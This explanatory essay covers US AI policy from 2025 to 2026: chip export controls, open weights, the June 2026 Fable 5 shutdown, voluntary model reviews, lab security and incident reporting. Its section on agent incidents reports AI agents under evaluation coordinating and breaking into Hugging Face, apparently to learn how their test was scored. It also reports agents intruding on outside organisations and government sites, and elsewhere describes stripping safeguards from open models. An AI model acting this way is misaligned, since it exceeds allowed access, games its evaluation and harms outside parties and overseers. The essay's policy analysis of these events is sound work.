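The three chip bills headed for the annual defence bill would tighten the controls in different ways. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Trump has also said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the block on Blackwell sales would mostly turn his policy into law.

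The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls to those countries' companies anyway. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the aim as compelling allies to stop selling such equipment to China. The satellite history suggests that allied manufacturers could respond by redesigning their machines to avoid American parts. That would take them much longer than it took satellite makers, because the most advanced machines depend on American components that few others can make.

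An earlier draft would have banned those manufacturers from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised text requires them to get permission instead. The change is a concession to industry, but it may also preserve some leverage, because a Chinese factory that relies on Dutch technicians could lose their services. The technicians also see what the factory is doing.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of tracking their location or checking inventories. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Townhall reports. Since then, Nvidia has announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can show American auditors where its chips are. The government still could not recall a tracked chip, but it would learn sooner that the chip had gone missing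 and could stop further sales to whoever lost it. But tracking may make foreign buyers trust American chips less. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible "backdoors" in an earlier chip.

Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. Eastland reports that this time the three bills survived the negotiations with few changes.

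### Open weights

Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations, and that officials would have refused licences by default outside the 18 allies. The rule did not cover open weights, so a company that needed a licence to send a closed model to one customer in Brazil could have published the weights for anyone to download without one. The rule's repeal ended the control on closed weights.

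Publishing is the extreme case of release, because it gives up nearly all of a supplier's advantages at once.

| What the foreign user gets | Can the supplier cut it off? | Can the supplier see how it is used? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | Yes, at once | Largely, though resellers can hide customers |
| Rented chips in another country | Usually, through the operator | Partly |
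| Purchased chips | No, but it can refuse repairs and later models | Little, without tracking |
| Published weights | No | No |

Supporters of open weights therefore argue from influence instead. Trump's AI Action Plan says that open models could become global standards in business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". Programmers who learn on American models may build products around them and later buy American chips and services. If American companies stop publishing, those programmers can use Chinese models, as many already do, and some of these models repeat Beijing's positions on political subjects. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of new open-model downloads over a year, slightly more than American developers.

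It is less clear how much control this influence gives. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model from the American company Meta for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little more than object. American influence over ordinary software firms may be real but useless for restraining the users who most worry US officials.

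Supporters also argue that publication makes models safer, because outsiders can examine them. Encryption is good evidence for this. In 1994 the US government was promoting Clipper, an encryption chip whose secret design let officials recover the keys. The researcher Matt Blaze obtained a test version and found a way to defeat the recovery feature. The modern standard, AES, came out of a public competition in which experts tried to break each other's designs. Researchers with a model's weights can likewise study how it works inside, which they can't do through a chat window.

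But a programmer who finds a flaw in encryption software can send everyone a repaired version, while anyone who prefers a dangerous version of an open model can keep it even after the developer publishes a better one. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing them with one graphics chip, in one minute for a small Llama 3 model and 30 minutes for a larger one.

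Some safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data for their models, so that the models never learned the material. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models. Filtering is also less promising for preventing hacking, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

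In the earlier model, publication means that $g$ is zero, so the condition $f + g > 1$ can't hold and publishing never reduces misuse by itself. At best it leaves misuse unchanged, when $f$ is 1 because people can already download something equally capable. The danger of an open release therefore depends heavily on what others have already published. An American company that publishes a model no better than the best Chinese open model adds little to what attackers have and can still compete for influence. If it publishes a frontier model instead, attackers get those abilities about four months sooner, based on Epoch AI's average lag for open models, and defenders have that much less time to prepare.

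This suggests a narrow control of the kind Gates wanted. A government could leave most open models alone and delay only those that are clearly better at hacking or biology than anything already public. Such a rule would stop working soon after a Chinese company published an equal model. It would also need good tests before release, and even these can miss something. Users often improve an open model after its release by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model that passes at release may fail a few months later, when nobody can withdraw it.

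## Whether a state can oversee developers it does not regulate

A government that wants to delay only the most dangerous models must identify them before their developers publish or sell them. It can ask the developers for information or require them to provide it. Critics of deregulation think voluntary requests will fail when the information matters most, and that a state without rules also lacks moderate ways to act on what it learns.

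### Knowledge and graded powers

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell officials that it is training a large model. Tests show what the finished model can do, and incident notices show what has gone wrong with it. A security standard makes the model harder to steal. Legal authority over releases lets officials order a repair, limit who may use a model, or stop the release. A state with none of these powers has to rely on persuasion until its officials are alarmed enough to use an emergency law written for something else.

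Suppose a government hears that someone has got around a model's safeguards. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the flaw is serious, in which case doing nothing would cost 100. Shutting the model down would cost 20, which is less than the expected cost of 30 from doing nothing, so the government shuts it down. If it could first run a reliable test that cost 2, it would shut the model down only if the flaw was serious, and the expected cost would fall to 8. If it could then order a repair for 5 instead of a shutdown, the expected cost would fall to 3.5.

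The test also prevents the opposite mistake. If the chance of a serious flaw were only 10%, a government without a test would do nothing, and its expected loss would be 10, compared with 4 if it had the test.

These invented numbers depend on a quick and accurate test, which requires skilled staff. The federal testing centre that examined Kimi K3 gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. A law requiring developers to submit their models for testing would achieve little unless Congress also paid for testers.

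### What the 2023 order required

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 let the federal government collect information from AI developers but not halt their work. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring detailed quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

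The order also started work on a rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The order set no security standard and gave no one the power to block a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these duties small compared with the system Trump's officials later built.

The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the next period as more than a year of a "totally hands-off approach" to federal regulation, though the Commerce Department's testing centre still examined models that companies chose to submit. California's SB 53 has filled part of the gap since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic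 risks from models they use internally. That office has no spies, weapons laboratories or authority over exports.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made government review of such models mandatory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* cites reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with each model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, made the review voluntary and shortened the period to 30 days.

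Under the order, national security agencies run classified tests to decide which models count as "covered". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before release, and that the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that also get the model early. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

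On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by means other than the order. Anthropic had trained Fable 5, the public model, to refuse harmful requests, and a separate filter screened what users typed. Mythos 5 came from the same base model without those refusals, and only selected organisations could use it.

The episode began when security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble that followed. It ended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. According to Anthropic, the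 letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

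Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Mythos 5 was probably the best model for finding flaws but far from unbeatable. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) also reports his view that many people partly blamed Anthropic, which had promoted Mythos as far beyond every other model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government never published the evidence needed to rebut the company's claims.

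On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order. Three days later OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Around the same time, more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. On 30 June Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, 18 days after the shutdown. In return it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

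These events suggest that a government can act against a developer it does not regulate. The Commerce Department took two of the world's best models offline in one evening. It already had access to them through an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. But it had no set procedure for checking Amazon's claim and no remedy that fitted the problem. Export controls usually target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this order covered every foreigner and every purpose.

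The shutdown may also have weakened American influence abroad. Hendrix reports that it alarmed foreign governments, which had to consider whether they could rely on American AI. A supplier that cuts customers off without giving a reason loses some of its leverage over them, because they look for another supplier.

### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. It is unsettled whether this applies to someone who types a question into a hosted model. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves its American server. The government lifted the restrictions a week after the first lawsuit, so the courts may never decide the issue.

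An article in Just Security argues that a president can't create a mandatory licensing scheme for AI models without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. If that is right, Trump could not lawfully have ordered every developer to apply for a licence in June, even though one of his cabinet secretaries had just imposed a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

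The Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing, because companies can neither trace the decisions nor dispute them. A formal licence at least comes with criteria, a deadline and usually a right of appeal. Cato opposes regulation, so its criticism is good evidence that the absence of rules does not always leave companies freer.

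### The case for a standing agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers written for the purpose. It would need enough money, safeguards against capture, and eventually arrangements for allies to recognise each other's reviews. Capture means that the companies an agency is supposed to supervise come to steer its decisions, or that whoever holds power does. Rasser replies that June was already a case of capture, because officials acted on one technology company's unchecked claim about another. (Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models.)

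The episode also came three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some people saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on whether it was. Even if the technical case against Fable 5 was sound, a standing agency would have tested that case using the same procedure it applied to every company.

The Atlantic Council article is more specific about limits on emergency powers. It proposes that the testing centre lead the reviews, and that the Commerce Department's export office restrict a model only after a written finding from the centre. Congress would be told of the restriction within 48 hours, and the restriction would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June restriction, which lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because someone would have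 had to examine Amazon's claim and sign the conclusion.

The same article points out that a company has a reason to disclose less if its disclosures can lead to a ban on its product. A state that gains more power over developers may therefore learn less from them, unless it makes reporting compulsory and can punish concealment.

### The voluntary review since August

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials showed it to invited companies the next day, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed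 logs of who uses them.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls this de facto licensing. In his view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. His best evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch at the government's request, and launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

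OpenAI could legally have refused, so this was not strictly licensing. But it decided two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner's description fits the big closed-model companies, which have government contracts and foreign sales to lose. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

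The framework also leaves out models with open weights. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending it to such models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. They also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Models that near release are the easiest to judge, but by then a company may have used an earlier version in its own laboratories for months, and the review won't show officials what happened there.

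By October, the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with allied governments. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but secrecy is harder to justify for the thresholds. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules on encryption long specified key lengths in public while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A developer could therefore tell from the published rules whether they applied to it.

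The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill by a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and generally carry out its recommendations before they deploy the models. The table compares the bill, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, with the two procedures the government used in 2026.

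| | Voluntary framework | June order to Anthropic | American AI Security Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Export-control law, in dispute | New statute |
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Time limit | 30 days | None announced; lasted 18 days | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| If officials miss the deadline | Developer may release | Not applicable | Developer may release |

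A company that passed the compulsory review would wait two months at most, unless it had to make changes. As with Baidu's chatbot, developers would lose sales during the wait but could keep training the next model, so the bill would reduce the United States' lead only slightly.

### Laboratory security

A developer that passes every review can still have its model stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who look for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the world's most capable intelligence services, and level 5 should stop those services' highest-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach level 5 soon, and that any company would need government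 help to reach it.

Companies have too little reason to pay for the higher levels of security. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer keeps its product and most of its customers. Much of the damage falls on others, such as the victims of attacks that use the stolen model, competing American laboratories that also lose their lead, and the armed forces.

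Suppose a security programme costs a company $500 million and cuts the risk of theft from 30% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the programme saves it $200 million on average, so it doesn't buy it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $4 billion, the programme is worth $1 billion to everyone together, twice its price. (The figures are invented.)

Competition makes the problem worse, because strict security slows researchers down. They can't copy files freely, work from anywhere or install whatever software they like. A company that accepts these limits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. A common standard would remove that disadvantage among American companies, though not against Chinese ones. Level 5 would probably slow research more than any safety rule now in force in the United States. A government would have to weigh months of delay against the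 risk that a single theft would wipe out the whole lead.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who could act before the new Congress meets.

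If companies spend too little on security, the government could respond without regulating them. It could pay for the guards and equipment, or have the NSA help the laboratories for free, and a supporter of deregulation could accept both. But someone would still have to check that the money had bought real protection, which requires access that is either required by law or granted by contract. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their model weights, but it sets no minimum standard. The federal framework requires secure storage only during the weeks of the review, though the weights could also be stolen before or after it.

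How urgent this is depends on how much theft already happens. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. 80,000 Hours, which campaigns on AI risk, offers no direct evidence. Chinese companies' public models still trail by about seven months, which suggests that those companies are not simply copying stolen frontier models. However, an intelligence service could secretly use a stolen model without sharing it with them.

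### AI agents that broke into other computers

The most serious known AI failure of 2026 happened during a company's internal tests, so a review before release would not have caught it. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

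METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack a week after the attack ended, and the government is very unlikely to have known sooner. It is not clear when the company first told federal officials. No federal law specific to AI set a deadline for telling them.

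In other cases the delay was longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest incident was in April, three to four months before the public learned of it. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The officials responsible for those sites may have noticed something earlier, but they would have had trouble telling a stray agent from a foreign spy.

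California's reporting duty might not have helped. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But most of its categories of incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, so the state would learn little from them about near-disasters. The Hugging Face attack apparently hurt nobody. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether the attack met that definition.

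Federal agencies have since written better definitions. On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies for technical standards and cybersecurity published ten recommended practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

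The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count under this definition. But the practices are voluntary, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. If Anthropic discovered its April incident only in July, a duty to monitor agents and check the records promptly might have shortened the delay, but a reporting deadline would not have.

Aviation has a way to get safety reports from people who might otherwise fear punishment. American airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately. For lesser events, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has run this system since 1976, and it works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A similar system for AI would answer the Atlantic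 Council article's worry that disclosures could lead to bans. It might work less well with companies than with pilots, because there are so few developers that they would be easy to identify even without their names.

Congress has begun work on compulsory reporting. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a Republican bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it received a report of a serious incident.

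### Capture, moats and speed

Formal powers can also be abused. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government that controls a laboratory's access to revenue can extract concessions, which could at first concern safety and eventually what models may say. Conner imagines a related danger, in which an administration secretly makes one political party a "trusted partner" and gives it the best model before an election. He says the present system would allow this, but does not claim that it has happened.

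Both are right that control over releases is tempting to misuse, but the abuses they describe depend on secrecy. A statute that set public criteria, required written reasons and allowed challenges in court would make favouritism harder to hide. It would not stop a determined president, who could appoint loyal officials to the agency. According to the Associated Press report in América TeVé, officials at the federal testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress their findings. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

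Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors. This happens in many industries because compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. It is a good reason to doubt rules that the leading laboratories request, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic now support.

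But an informal system can protect incumbents too. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the August framework are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up can't plan for a rule it has never seen, even if it could hire a lawyer to read a published one.

Lawmakers can also limit how much a rule protects large companies from competitors by choosing whom it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. A small company would then have no duties, however capable its model was. This approach also suits the incidents of 2026, since officials could ask how a laboratory runs its agents and guards its weights before it has a product to sell. Its weakness is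 that a small company could build something dangerous without anyone in government knowing.

The best reply from supporters of voluntary cooperation is that it adapts faster than legislation. Officials drew up the August framework in two months, and federal agencies published their practices for AI agents three months after the attack on Hugging Face. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Over those 19 months, AI agents went from writing short programs to breaking into companies. A statute that described the risks of mid-2025 in detail would already be out of date.

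A legislature can avoid part of this problem by setting the duty in law and letting an agency update the details. Officials would keep some of the discretion that critics distrust, but they would have to use it in public. Voluntary cooperation also adapts quickly, but this means that it can end as quickly as it starts. A company can join within days of an embarrassing incident, then lose interest when attention moves elsewhere or a competitor that never joined starts taking its customers.

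A government can also learn a good deal about AI developers without any rules on AI. It has spies, it buys models for its own use, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony under consumer-protection law. These methods help most after something has gone wrong, or with companies that want government business.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

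The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the administration's main alternative to new rules. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to confirm that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord says only that making these steps law may make sense "over time". Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

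For two months the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place and will "aim to" have its board committee meet. In early December there was no sign yet of a completed audit, but the deadlines improve on the September text because outsiders can check them. In January anyone will be able to see whether a company has named its auditor, though not whether the auditor is competent.

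Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson and two other officials, including Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Rasser recalls that Michael had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon may hesitate to confide in a body he helps run.

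*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force started work in mid-October and told laboratories to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. That is more than Washington had asked of them in July. But no federal AI law penalizes laboratories that fail to report incidents, and the Force does not appear to have published any incident reports by early December. It is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Its report on risks and opportunities is due in February 2027, so it is too early to call the Force a failure.

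Even if the Accord were implemented better, internal teams and outside auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board rather than to a government office. If an auditor found in January that a laboratory's agents could escape their limits, federal law would let the company decide whether to tell the government.
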